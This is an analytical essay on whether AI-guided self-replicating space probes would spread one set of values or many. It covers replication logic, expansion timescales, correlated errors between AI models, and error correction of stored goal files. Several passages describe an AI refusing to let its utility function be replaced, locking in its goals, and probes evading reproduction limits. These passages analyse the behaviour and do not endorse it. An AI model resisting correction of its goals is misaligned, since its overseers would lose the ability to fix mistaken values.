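# Would expansion by self-replicating AI probes spread many values or one?

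## Self-replicating probes and the case for spreading many values

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that uses local material at its destination to build copies of itself and send them on. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. Michael Arbib first proposed such probes in the scientific literature in 1974, as Freitas and Merkle recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Nobody has built one. Such probes are attractive because the builders would pay only for the first one, and later ones would be made from the asteroids and moons that earlier probes reach.

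Most proposals for self-replicating probes are for exploration, but the probes could also found settlements by delivering a seed, the package of AI, stored information and machinery from which a colony grows. One argument in the ethics of space settlement holds that because nobody knows for certain which values are right, many independent colonies should try different ones, so that a moral mistake made on Earth would spoil only part of the future. This argument is weaker if every colony grows from a copy of one AI system with one fixed set of goals.

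### What a probe must carry

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, divided a probe into six modules: power generation, resource harvesting, replication, propulsion, control, and a module for communication and instruments. The replication module makes parts, mostly by 3D printing, and could also repair the other modules during a long flight. Their design, for a probe under 100 kilograms, could reproduce about 70% of its mass, but the microchips would have to come from Earth. A lineage of such probes, each built by the one before it, would end when the supply of chips ran out, so a lineage that crosses the Galaxy has to make its own computers. Partly for this reason, older designs were far heavier. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a machine that would need about 1,000 years per generation, given a tenfold improvement in the manufacturing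 technology of the time.

Such a craft could not be steered from home, because even the nearest star is 4.2 light years away and a question and its answer would take more than eight years. A Mars rover that meets something unexpected can stop and wait for orders, but Hein and Baxter (2018) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* that an interstellar probe cannot. They add that a fixed list of instructions would fail because asteroids, comets and moons differ in what they contain and how easily a machine can mine them, so the probe has to adapt its own design to what it finds. Borgue and Hein concluded that large-scale replication would take artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do a broad range of cognitive tasks at about the human level. The AI on board must therefore be free to rewrite much of what it passes on to the next probe. Whether it would also be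 free to rewrite its goals is a separate question, and an important one for whether the probes would spread many values or one.

### How a machine copies itself

A machine that builds another machine needs a description of it. To copy itself, a machine would seem to need a description that includes a description of itself, and so on without end. In lectures in 1949, von Neumann avoided this regress by using one stored description in two ways.

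Von Neumann's system has three parts. A constructor, A, reads a description and builds the machine it describes. A copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller, C, runs the other two in sequence. B copies the description, A builds the new machine from it, and C attaches the copy to the new machine and releases both. If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, the system (A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C) attached produces another (A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C) attached. The historical survey *From Idea to Reality* notes that the design left out fuel, energy and self-maintenance. The design therefore solves the logical problem of self-replication but little of the engineering.

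Von Neumann then added a fourth part, D, which can be any machine at all. The system builds D along with everything else but doesn't need it to copy itself. He showed that a random change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, while a change to the description of D gives offspring that reproduce as well as before and pass on the altered D. If the part of a seed that fixes its goals resembles D, a probe could acquire different goals and go on multiplying. The comparison is imperfect because an intelligent probe's goals also guide its decision to reproduce. An error that removed the goal of building more probes would end the lineage, just as a broken constructor would.

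### How long it would take

Estimates of how long it would take to fill the Galaxy differ largely because they are based on different speeds. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart assumed a tenth of the speed of light and calculated 650,000 years, with an upper limit of 2 million, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Borgue and Hein cite about half a million years at the same speed. The physicist Frank Tipler, who put self-replicating machines at the centre of the argument in 1980, gave a figure of less than 300 million years but assumed only "present-day rocket technology", in a passage that Quotewise reproduces.

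Slower probes can gain speed from the motion of stars they swing around. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated probes that start at 3 × 10⁻⁵ *c*, roughly the speed of Voyager 1, in a box of up to 200,000 stars. A single probe under its own power took about 10¹⁰ years to visit them all. Self-replication cut this by a factor of about a thousand. Self-replicating probes that also used slingshots reached about 0.01*c* and finished in about a million years. A rough extrapolation to the whole Galaxy gave 10⁸ years for powered flight and 10⁷ with slingshots.

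The figure for powered flight is hard to accept as it stands. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ *c* a craft covers 3,000 light years in 10⁸ years, but the Galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light years wide, so a crossing would take over 3 billion years. The slingshot figure is consistent with the disc's width, provided the probes stay near their top speed. Either way, a lineage that crosses the disc in hops of ten light years would run to some 10,000 generations.

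Self-replicating probes could also spread between galaxies. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, modelled this spread, allowing for the expansion of the universe. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, a rate of about one per million galaxies would be enough for fronts moving at 0.1*c* to have filled half the universe by today. At close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. The model is deliberately simple, with only three parameters, and doesn't account for probes that fail or change. Even so, it suggests how many probes could descend from a single launch, and so how much could depend on the values of the first one.

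### The pluralist hedge

To hedge is to spread one's stake so that no single mistake is ruinous. The pluralist hedge spreads resources over colonies with different values, so that one moral mistake does not decide the whole future. As an argument for expansion it has four steps:

1. People alive today may be wrong about which values are right.
2. If civilisation expands to many star systems, the colonies will hold different values.
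3. If the colonies hold different values, a single moral mistake will not decide the whole future.
4. Expansion therefore protects the future against present moral errors.

The first premise is modest, because many past societies accepted slavery with a clear conscience, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to have made no comparable mistake. The second is a prediction. Two published discussions of space settlement give reasons to believe it, though neither argues for spreading many values as a hedge. The third needs more care, because the amount of protection depends on how the colonies differ and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

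Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, makes a similar argument about survival. A catastrophe causes extinction only if it reaches every pocket of humanity, so distant colonies would greatly lower the risk by making those pockets independent of one another. He also cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can control only places a one-way message can reach within about three months. Even the nearest star is far beyond that limit, so colonies would have to govern themselves, and Gottlieb expects the risk of "value drift" to grow with the distance between them. He considers this a danger, though a defender of the hedge would consider some of the drift a benefit.

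The other discussion is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. It describes a utopian vision in which an "explosion of diversity" follows expansion, with people and machines founding many kinds of society. It then rejects this vision as "galactic anarchy" and proposes a common guardian in every colony. Yet it accepts the second premise's prediction that star systems across billions of galaxies would slowly diverge from their parent civilisations through cultural evolution and drift.

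### Copies of one AI

These grounds for expecting difference come from human history, or from societies that change as human ones do. Children reject what their parents taught them, and institutions far from the capital act independently. Kipping warns against applying such expectations to machines. He distinguishes the gradual settlement of inviting worlds by a biological species, with all its sociology, from the "indifferent, machine-like expansion" of probes.

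If every seed holds a copy of the same AI, the colonies might have very different industries and machines but would share the same terminal goals, the goals an agent pursues for their own sake. For example, an AI whose terminal goal is to map planets might build telescopes in one system and drilling rigs in another. When nearly all colonies share the same terminal goals, the result is a value monoculture. It provides no hedge against a mistake in those goals, because every colony that shares the goals also shares the mistake.

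Gottlieb's survival argument does not have this weakness. An asteroid that strikes Earth leaves a colony at another star unharmed, whatever that colony values. Distance does not protect the hedge in the same way, because a moral error in the seed travels with it to the new colony.

Millions of colonies too far apart to coordinate could still all want the same thing if they were copies, because copies have a common origin and can act alike without communicating. Kipping recalls that Wright and colleagues called it the "monocultural fallacy" to explain the absence of aliens by supposing that every civilisation makes the same choice. That criticism has force because the civilisations would have arisen separately, whereas copies would not. Nicholson and Forgan encountered a small example of copies acting alike when they designed their simulation, in which every probe is an exact copy of its parent.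 If two probes reached the same star and could not communicate, they might follow the same route from then on, because both would choose the next star by the same rule. The programmers had to add communication to keep the probes apart.

Sending human beings would not fully restore the second premise. In some proposals, a probe carries frozen embryos or genetic data and raises the first generation on arrival. Hein and Baxter write that the AI could presumably imprint these children with a chosen set of values, such as religious or libertarian ones, and they ask whether that would be right. They add that with looser conditioning, the children's values would depend more on the odd circumstances of growing up without human adults. Colonies raised this way might differ greatly from Earth but still resemble one another.

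### Why goals might stay fixed

A uniform start would matter less if the colonies could later find and correct their mistakes. Value lock-in could prevent that. It is the point after which the values held by powerful actors are very unlikely to leave a narrow range for a very long time. Lock-in would be harmless if the values were right, but the reason to hedge is that nobody can be sure they are. Gottlieb, following the philosopher Toby Ord, counts a collapse that permanently locks in bad values as an existential catastrophe because, like extinction, it destroys humanity's long-term potential. The decisive choices might also be made early and quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges that could arise if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years.

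Distance alone would not cause lock-in. A probe travelling at 0.1*c* takes a century to reach a star ten light years away, and a radio message sent 89 years after launch would still get there first. Engineers already update the software of spacecraft in flight. Lock-in would depend on whether the AI would accept new goals, and there is a general reason to expect it would not.

Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by a function *U*, and someone offers to replace *U* with a different function, *U′*. Let π be the plan that does best by *U*, and π′ the plan that does best by *U′*, which the agent would follow after the change. By definition, the expected value of *U* is at least as high under π as under π′. The agent still judges by *U* when it decides on the offer, so as a rule it has a reason to refuse and none to accept. The planet-mapping AI would foresee that it would map fewer planets if it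 had some other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008 as part of a broader case that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share certain habits, including protecting their goals. The argument also applies to offspring. A daughter probe with other goals would spend a star system's resources on something its parent does not value, so the parent has a motive to copy its goals exactly.

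A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. Hein and Baxter suggest it as a model for an advanced probe and say that such a probe could even set its own goals. They also say that how to ensure an AI that can change its utility function will do no harm is an open problem. But the machine has to prove that a rewrite is better according to its current utility function, which makes a real change of goals hard to justify.

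The argument shows only that an agent has a motive to keep its goals, and the agent may still fail to keep them. It applies to agents that have definite goals and foresee what a change would do, which may not describe some AI systems well. An agent can also serve its current goals better by adopting a new one. For example, a sincere desire for revenge may deter attackers better than a calculated threat. The most important exception comes from the AI's goal structure, which is its terminal goals together with the rules by which it interprets, ranks and revises them. If the AI revises its values under those rules in light of moral argument, then protecting its goal structure means protecting its openness to revision, and two copies with different experiences might end up with different values. This would not be goal drift, which is a change in an agent's goals that its original goal structure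 did not call for.

Self-replicating probes could spread many values even if they all started with the same ones. Copying errors might alter the goals of some lineages. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that errors would accumulate until the probes broke down, whereas Tipler expected careful designers to build in safeguards such as error correction. Learning could change an AI's goals even if every copy were perfect, and isolation could let small differences grow with nobody to reconcile them. If goals did vary, selection would favour the lineages that spread fastest, whatever the merit of their values. The builders could also put different values into different seeds before launch.

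## When many colonies spread moral risk

Colonies could diverge in many ways, but most of these differences would not protect the future against a moral mistake. Having many colonies spreads moral risk only if they would not all be wrong at the same time.

### Four ways in which colonies can differ

Suppose the builders give every seed a goal of creating as much happiness as possible that counts only the happiness of biological creatures. Suppose also that this is a mistake, because digital minds can suffer too.

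Colonies with this goal could still differ in their customs and art. One might be known for opera and another for ice sculpture, but both would neglect their digital workers, so this variety doesn't protect against the mistaken goal.

Colonies could also differ in their strategies for a shared goal. One might house its people on planets, while another builds rotating habitats in open space. If the habitats prove unhealthy, the planets are a useful backup. This variety protects against errors of fact, but the digital workers are no better off in either colony.

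Differences in terminal goals can protect against the mistake. If one colony's goal also includes digital happiness, that colony avoids the mistake from the start.

Colonies can also differ in how they revise their goals. Two colonies might both start out neglecting digital minds, but one must reconsider its goal whenever it meets a kind of mind its builders did not foresee, while the other is never allowed to change its goal. Only the first could correct the mistake. This protection is less certain, because a colony that can revise its goal could also abandon a good one.

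Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists some of the choices in such a procedure: how to resolve contradictions between preferences, how to weigh first intuitions against simple theories, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far to move from the starting point. Two colonies that start with the same goals could end up with very different ones if they make these choices differently.

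The same essay points out that two people may both accept classical utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, and still disagree about what wellbeing is and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. Copies of a seed that settles these questions will agree on them, but if the seed leaves them open, colonies that share the instruction to maximise happiness may fill their star systems with quite different things.

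Different terminal goals don't guarantee protection either. A colony devoted to knowledge and one devoted to beauty might both neglect digital minds.

### Variety as insurance and variety for its own sake

Conservationists have long given two reasons to value variety, and both apply to colonies. The International Union for Conservation of Nature described variety as "insurance" in 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, variety matters because it may bring benefits later. For example, a plant that nobody uses today might one day supply a medicine.

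Livermore argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that a diversity of subjective experience is good in its own right. This would be a reason to regret the extinction of a species useless to humans, and to protect endangered cultures and ways of life.

The philosopher Lily-Marlene Russow, quoted in *Environmental Diversity and the Value of the Unusual*, objected that valuing diversity would seem to give people a duty to create new species wherever possible, even bizarre ones with no purpose except to be different. By the same reasoning, somebody ought to found a colony that does nothing but count grains of sand. A defender can reply that diversity is one good among several and that the others often outweigh it. Forethought takes a similar view in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggesting that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal, as could one of very diverse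 but engineered drones.

The two reasons call for different kinds of variety. A single AI whose goal includes diversity could fill a thousand star systems with a thousand cultures, providing all the variety worth having for its own sake. But this would still be a value monoculture, so it would provide no insurance. Two colonies that look exactly alike but revise their goals by different rules add almost no diversity of experience, yet may add a good deal of insurance.

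### The effective number of colonies

If colonies tend to make the same mistakes, counting them overstates the protection they give. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number. The calculations below use invented probabilities for illustration.

Let there be *n* colonies, each with a probability *p* of having acceptable values, and let ρ be the correlation between any two colonies in having acceptable values. If ρ is 0, learning that one colony's values are acceptable tells an observer nothing about the next. If ρ is 1, all the colonies succeed or fail together. The share of colonies with acceptable values then has a variance of

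*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

With *m* fully independent colonies the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent colonies:

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

For a thousand colonies, the results are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of colonies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 91 |
| 0.1 | about 10 |
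| 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 removes more than nine-tenths of the apparent variety. Adding colonies can't make up for this, because the effective number of independent colonies never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, a million colonies are equivalent to no more than ten independent ones.

The formula comes from survey research, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that information sources with related errors are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Similarly, *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* explains that adding species to an ecological community makes it no more stable if the populations of all its species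 rise and fall in perfect step. The survival argument for settling space has the same limit. Gottlieb writes that settlement removes only the uncorrelated part of the risk, and he gives an artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals as an example of a danger that would probably reach every colony.

Exact copies with a fixed goal have a correlation of 1. Seeds from rival companies may not be much safer, judging by tests of existing AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

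More capable models may make more similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right over 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Among the study's six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies as within them. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger difference between models from the same source and models from different sources. In its panel of 21 model configurations, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the whole panel provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent votes.

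These studies measured errors in judging text, which are very different from a colony's terminal goals, so the figures can't be applied directly to colonies. But the results make it unsafe to assume that separate builders would produce independent seeds.

### One success or a larger share

Suppose each colony has a 20% chance of good values. With ten independent colonies, the chance that all ten turn out badly is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance of at least one success. With ten identical colonies, that chance is only 20%.

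If each colony has a 20% chance of being good, the expected share of good colonies is 20% whether the colonies are independent or copies of one another. Ten independent colonies will usually include one, two or three good ones, while ten copies will be either all good or all bad. Independence makes it unlikely that every colony is bad, but it also cuts the chance that all ten are good from 20% to about one in ten million.

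A 20% chance may be too high, and a lower chance would mean that a hedge needs more independent colonies. Forethought lists many questions that a future civilisation could get wrong, such as how much suffering to accept for the sake of autonomy and whether to value the near future above the distant future. It suggests that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, so that a low score on any one of them would greatly reduce the total. If a colony had to answer five independent questions correctly, with a 50% chance on each, its chance of good values would be about 3%. Ten independent colonies would then have a 27% chance of at least one success, and a hundred would have a 96% chance.

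The effective number describes how widely the share of good colonies is likely to vary, but it is a poor guide to the chance of getting at least one good colony. Hossain and colleagues likewise warn that the effective number of a panel does not predict how often its majority vote will be right. A fleet of 1,000 seeds might contain 990 copies and ten seeds that are independent of the copies and of one another. If every seed has a 20% chance of good values, the effective number, using the average correlation over all pairs, is about 1.02, barely above the 1 of a pure monoculture. But the chance of at least one good colony is 91%.

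### When the hedge pays

If the value of the future is proportional to the number of good colonies, hedging does not raise its expected value, because the ten independent colonies and the ten copies both produce two good colonies on average.

The result changes if value has diminishing returns, so that the first good colony adds more than the tenth. For example, if value grows with the square root of the share of good colonies and equals 1 when all ten are good, the expected value is 0.20 for the copies and about 0.41 for the independent colonies.

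Biologists have studied a similar gamble in desert plants. A plant whose seeds all germinate in the same year does very well if it rains and dies out if it doesn't. A plant whose seeds germinate in different years multiplies more slowly but survives a drought. Biologists call this second strategy diversifying bet-hedging. It works because reproduction multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage's long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its results, as *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains. A single year with no survivors reduces that mean to zero. The value of one colony does not multiply the value of another in this way, so the case for spreading moral risk across colonies needs an ethical reason for diminishing returns.

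Moral theories differ on whether value has diminishing returns to resources. Forethought calls a view linear if the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. A bounded view sets a ceiling on value. If the ceiling is low enough, a civilisation can come close to it by "getting things right rarely, but *enough*". For anyone who cares mainly that a good civilisation exists somewhere, raising the chance of at least one from 20% to 89% is nearly all that matters.

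Forethought doubts that many plausible views put the kind of ceiling on value that the hedge requires. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would probably make no difference in practice. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity adds so little to the total that the returns on its contribution barely diminish. The hedge works only if the ceiling applies to the difference that humanity itself makes.

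A mistaken colony may also create suffering, which is worse than being worthless. A bounded view can apply its ceiling to the good minus the bad, or apply it to the good alone and subtract the bad afterwards. Forethought considers the second method more natural. Under it, once the good is near its ceiling, more good then adds very little, but a small amount of bad can still subtract a lot. Forethought calculates that a future could fail to be mostly great if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad ends. On a view this demanding, if every mistaken colony creates suffering, the hedge does harm even if no colony ever attacks another. The ten copies have a 20% chance of avoiding all suffering, compared with one in ten million for the ten independent colonies.

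Trade can make variety worthwhile even if value is linear. Forethought suggests that groups that care only about bliss and groups that care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose a mistaken colony could use a tenth of its resources to serve the right values without setting back its own goals, but would do so only if it could bargain with a colony that held those values. In the example of ten colonies, the independent ones would then be worth about 2.7 good colonies on average. The copies would still be worth only 2, because when they are wrong, no colony holds the right values and can bargain for them.

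Such bargains may be rare between linear views, since each is likely to favour one very particular use of resources. Forethought also notes that people with similar views can have the least to offer each other. Two believers who worship different gods can't both dedicate the same temple to their own god, but either might strike a good bargain with an environmentalist. Trade also risks inviting threats. A colony that does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from a colony that does. If colonies sometimes carried out such threats, the losses could exceed the gains from trade. Colonies with identical impartial goals would have little reason to threaten one another.

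Learning could bring even larger gains. If every colony could recognise a good colony and adopt its values, ten independent colonies would have an 89% chance of all ending up good. But it is harder to tell whether a colony has good values than whether an engine works. Mistaken colonies would also need procedures that let them change their goals, and an AI that protects its current goals would refuse to change them. Agreement among colonies would help only if they had reached their views independently, because a thousand copies agreeing is no better evidence than one copy's opinion. In Kohli's tests, methods for combining the models' votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

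### If the copied goal is right

If the goal in the seed is right, every copy produces a good colony, and variety wastes the resources it diverts to other goals. That waste could be large. Forethought argues that the best possible use of resources may be far more valuable than almost any other. On a linear view, a colony of free and happy people could still miss most of the value its star might have provided.

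A monoculture can be the best choice even if its builders doubt that they have found the right goal. Suppose the builders give their favourite theory a 40% chance of being right and each rival theory 10%. Moving half the seeds to rival theories would lower the expected share of good colonies from 40% to 25%. If value rises linearly with the number of good colonies, and the colonies can neither trade nor learn, the builders do best to copy their favourite theory into every seed.

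Biologists regard a loss in average success as essential to hedging. A strategy counts as bet-hedging only if it accepts that loss to reduce variation, according to *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*. In a small example from the tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective number from about 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just three of the strong models.

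The case for copying a favourite theory depends heavily on the linear view, which has consequences that many people would reject. On that view, a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a happy and abundant civilisation confined to the solar system. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that value is linear, and so a reason to hedge. The builders may be as unsure whether value is linear as they are about the goal itself.

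A few independent seeds could reduce moral risk considerably while taking up only a small share of the colonies. Forethought notes that a small fraction of all resources might come close to satisfying the moral views that are easiest to satisfy. In the fleet of 990 copies and ten independent seeds, including the ten sacrifices at most 1% of the colonies if the copied goal is right. If it is wrong, there is still an 89% chance that at least one colony has good values, provided that the 990 leave the ten alone.

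## How faithfully a goal can be copied

Probes that start with the same goal could end up with different ones if they made mistakes copying it. A lineage might go through 10,000 generations as it crosses the Galaxy, so even rare mistakes could add up. But engineers already know how to stop digital errors from accumulating, and the same methods could keep a goal unchanged for a very long time.

The goal would have to be digital, but it could be much more than a short list of rules. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest storing values in a whole mind, such as an AI or a digital emulation of a human brain. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology, because their writing records too little of what they thought. A stored mind could consider the new case and give a judgment. Such a mind is still a string of bits (ones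 and zeros), so a probe could copy it exactly even if nobody understood how it worked.

### From parent to daughter

A carefully designed probe would carry several copies of its goal file in separate memory units. Over a century of flight, radiation and ageing would flip some of the bits, and the damage would build up. According to Science Frontiers, one objection *Physics Today* readers raised in 1982 to Tipler's case for self-replicating probes was that space radiation might alter a machine's programs enough to change its objectives.

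The probe makes repairs by comparing the copies bit by bit. Where they differ, it keeps the bit found in most copies and rewrites the others to match. It can do this during the flight as well as on arrival.

After building a daughter, the parent writes the repaired file into the daughter's blank memory and verifies the copy, for example with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. If the daughter's file gives a different checksum from the original, the parent writes the file again or scraps the daughter.

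In the last step, installation, the daughter's computer loads the file and starts to run it. Even a perfect file is little use if the computer runs it wrongly. The parent could test for this by giving the daughter sample decisions and comparing its answers with the known ones.

The parent also has to decide which version of the file to pass on, since it may have learned a great deal by the time it reproduces. If it copies its current mind, the daughter inherits everything the parent has learned, along with any change of goals that came with it. If it copies an untouched master file, the daughter starts with the original goals but has to relearn what the parent learned.

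### Voting among copies

Suppose the goal file has a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in each generation. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, give this as a typical error rate for spacecraft communications.

With a single copy and no repair, about 1,000 bits flip in each generation. After 10,000 generations about 10 million bits are wrong, or 1% of the file.

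With three copies, an error survives the vote only if the same bit flips in at least two of them during one generation. For any given bit, the chance of this is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². Multiplying by a billion bits and 10,000 generations gives about 30 wrong bits in the last probe's goal file. With five copies, the same bit has to flip in at least three, and the expected number of wrong bits falls to 0.0001. This means there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the last probe's goal file differs at all from the first one's.

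| Copies | Chance of an uncorrected error, per bit per generation | Expected wrong bits after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | about 10 million |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | about 30 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | about 0.0001 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These results depend on regular repair. If the probes corrected the three copies by majority vote only once, after all 10,000 generations, about 300,000 bits would be wrong instead of 30. Repairing the copies a thousand times per generation, or about every five weeks on a century-long flight, would reduce the number of wrong bits from 30 to 0.03.

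If a copy of a large neural network had thirty wrong bits in every billion, most of those errors would probably make no noticeable difference on their own. But if one of them reversed the sign of the number that the AI tries to maximise, the AI would work against its original goal.

A whole mind might take up far more than a billion bits, but a few extra copies would make up for this. If the file were a million times larger, five copies would leave about 100 wrong bits after 10,000 generations, and seven would leave about 0.0004.

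The calculation so far follows one lineage, but a galaxy full of probes would contain many. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) puts the number of replications in a galactic mission at about 100 billion, roughly one for every star. With five copies, about 1,000 of them would introduce a wrong bit. With seven, the chance of this happening even once in the Galaxy is 0.35%.

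Ellery and Eiben describe error-correcting codes that protect data as well as whole extra copies do, but with much less storage. One that spacecraft use, a Reed–Solomon code, adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. It needs 14% more storage, whereas keeping five copies needs 400% more. With eight-bit symbols, the expected number of blocks that this code would fail to repair over the 10,000 generations is below 10⁻⁵⁰. No real machine is that reliable, so the figure means only that random bit errors no longer matter and that any failure will come from something the calculation leaves out.

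### The conditions for error correction

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values without loss for millions of years and perhaps far longer, mainly because the chance of an uncorrected error falls exponentially as the number of copies rises. The chance of error in a long calculation falls in the same way if a computer splits the calculation into parts, runs each part on several pieces of hardware, and passes on the most common answer. If the original calculation takes *w* steps, the protected version takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is huge.

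Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attach two conditions: the data must be discrete, and the errors must be independent to some degree.

Discrete data can take only certain values, such as 0 and 1. If the charge that represents a 1 weakens slightly, the memory still reads it as a 1 and can write it back at full strength, so small disturbances disappear. An analogue device can take any value in a range, so a slightly wrong value looks just like a right one and goes uncorrected. Almost all present AI systems run on discrete numbers. Finnveden and his co-authors add that digital computers can imitate analogue ones to any desired precision.

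Some designs for self-replicating machines would break this condition. Ellery and Eiben want a machine that can make its own computers from lunar material, and they propose vacuum tubes. Digital computers built from tubes would be enormous, so the machine would store its program digitally but run it on analogue neural networks. No two handmade circuits would be quite alike, so each network would need some fine-tuning. But Ellery and Eiben would also like to forbid the machine to adjust itself, so that its behaviour stays known, and they call this conflict a quandary. In such a machine, the stored goal could be copied perfectly in every generation while the circuits that act on it varied slightly from one probe to the next.

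Independent errors are harder to guarantee. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits together, however they are encoded. Smaller shared faults would also spoil the example above. If one error in a thousand came from a fault in the copying device and struck the same bit in every copy, the lineage would end with about 10,000 wrong bits, whether it carried three copies or three hundred.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are damaged or lost. Destroying the information would then take a disaster that reached every site at once. A probe between stars can't do this because all its copies are within a few metres of one another. It could still check its file on arrival if its parent system sent the correct checksum by radio. A 256-bit checksum would be enough, so the message could be very short.

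Finnveden and his co-authors are more confident about preserving information than about preventing every change of values, because error correction doesn't prevent changes that come from correctly processing new information.

### Mutant probes

In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no wise civilisation would build self-replicating probes. As Wiley recounts, they feared that a mutation might lead probes to destroy their makers' home world or escape every limit on their reproduction. The mutants would then spread until they had turned all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes.

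Tipler had already answered this concern in the 1980 paper that Sagan and Newman attacked. He accepted that mutation was a danger but pointed out that machines, unlike organisms, have designers, who could build in restrictions so basic that any mutated probe would never function. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough.

Tipler's proposal closes a gap in von Neumann's scheme, in which the part called D can change without affecting the machine's ability to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle explain that von Neumann let his design survive some mutations because he wanted to know how machines might evolve to perform more complex tasks. Designers who want to prevent evolution would make reproduction depend on D. For example, they could encrypt the probe's construction plans with a key calculated from the goal file. If a single bit of the goal changed, the probe would calculate the wrong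 key and be unable to read the plans. This would protect against accidental changes, but an AI that changed its goals on purpose could decrypt the plans first.

The more damaged files a mission produces, the stronger the check has to be. A 32-bit checksum misses about one damaged file in 4.3 billion. If each of the 100 billion replications in a galactic mission produced one damaged file, about 23 would go undetected. A 256-bit checksum would almost certainly catch them all.

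The check can also break. Human cells have a comparable safeguard in the gene p53, which stops a cell with damaged DNA from dividing. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, notes that p53 mutations are frequent in most cancers, at rates of up to 50%. A cell that loses p53 can keep dividing despite its damaged DNA. Similarly, a mutant probe could reproduce if one fault changed its goal and another disabled its check. Several separate checks would make this less likely, as long as one fault could not disable them all.

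Wiley uses cancer to make the opposite point. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of replications in a galactic mission, yet many people never develop a malignant tumour. He infers that the risk of even one "cancer" among a galaxy's probes would be about 100,000 times lower than one person's risk, before counting the advantages of deliberate engineering.

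Comparing probe replication to cell division assumes that a probe copies itself as safely as a cell divides, but cells' safeguards have evolved over billions of years and nobody has yet built a self-replicating probe. The comparison also ignores that most human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions, while a line of probes might continue for thousands of generations. Mutant probes would also have no host whose death could end their line, as a patient's death normally ends a tumour.

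Wiley also argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a person, so it should notice if one of its offspring were badly abnormal. The parent would then be checking behaviour as well as the copied bits. This would also make the probes more alike, since the parent would judge its offspring by its own values.

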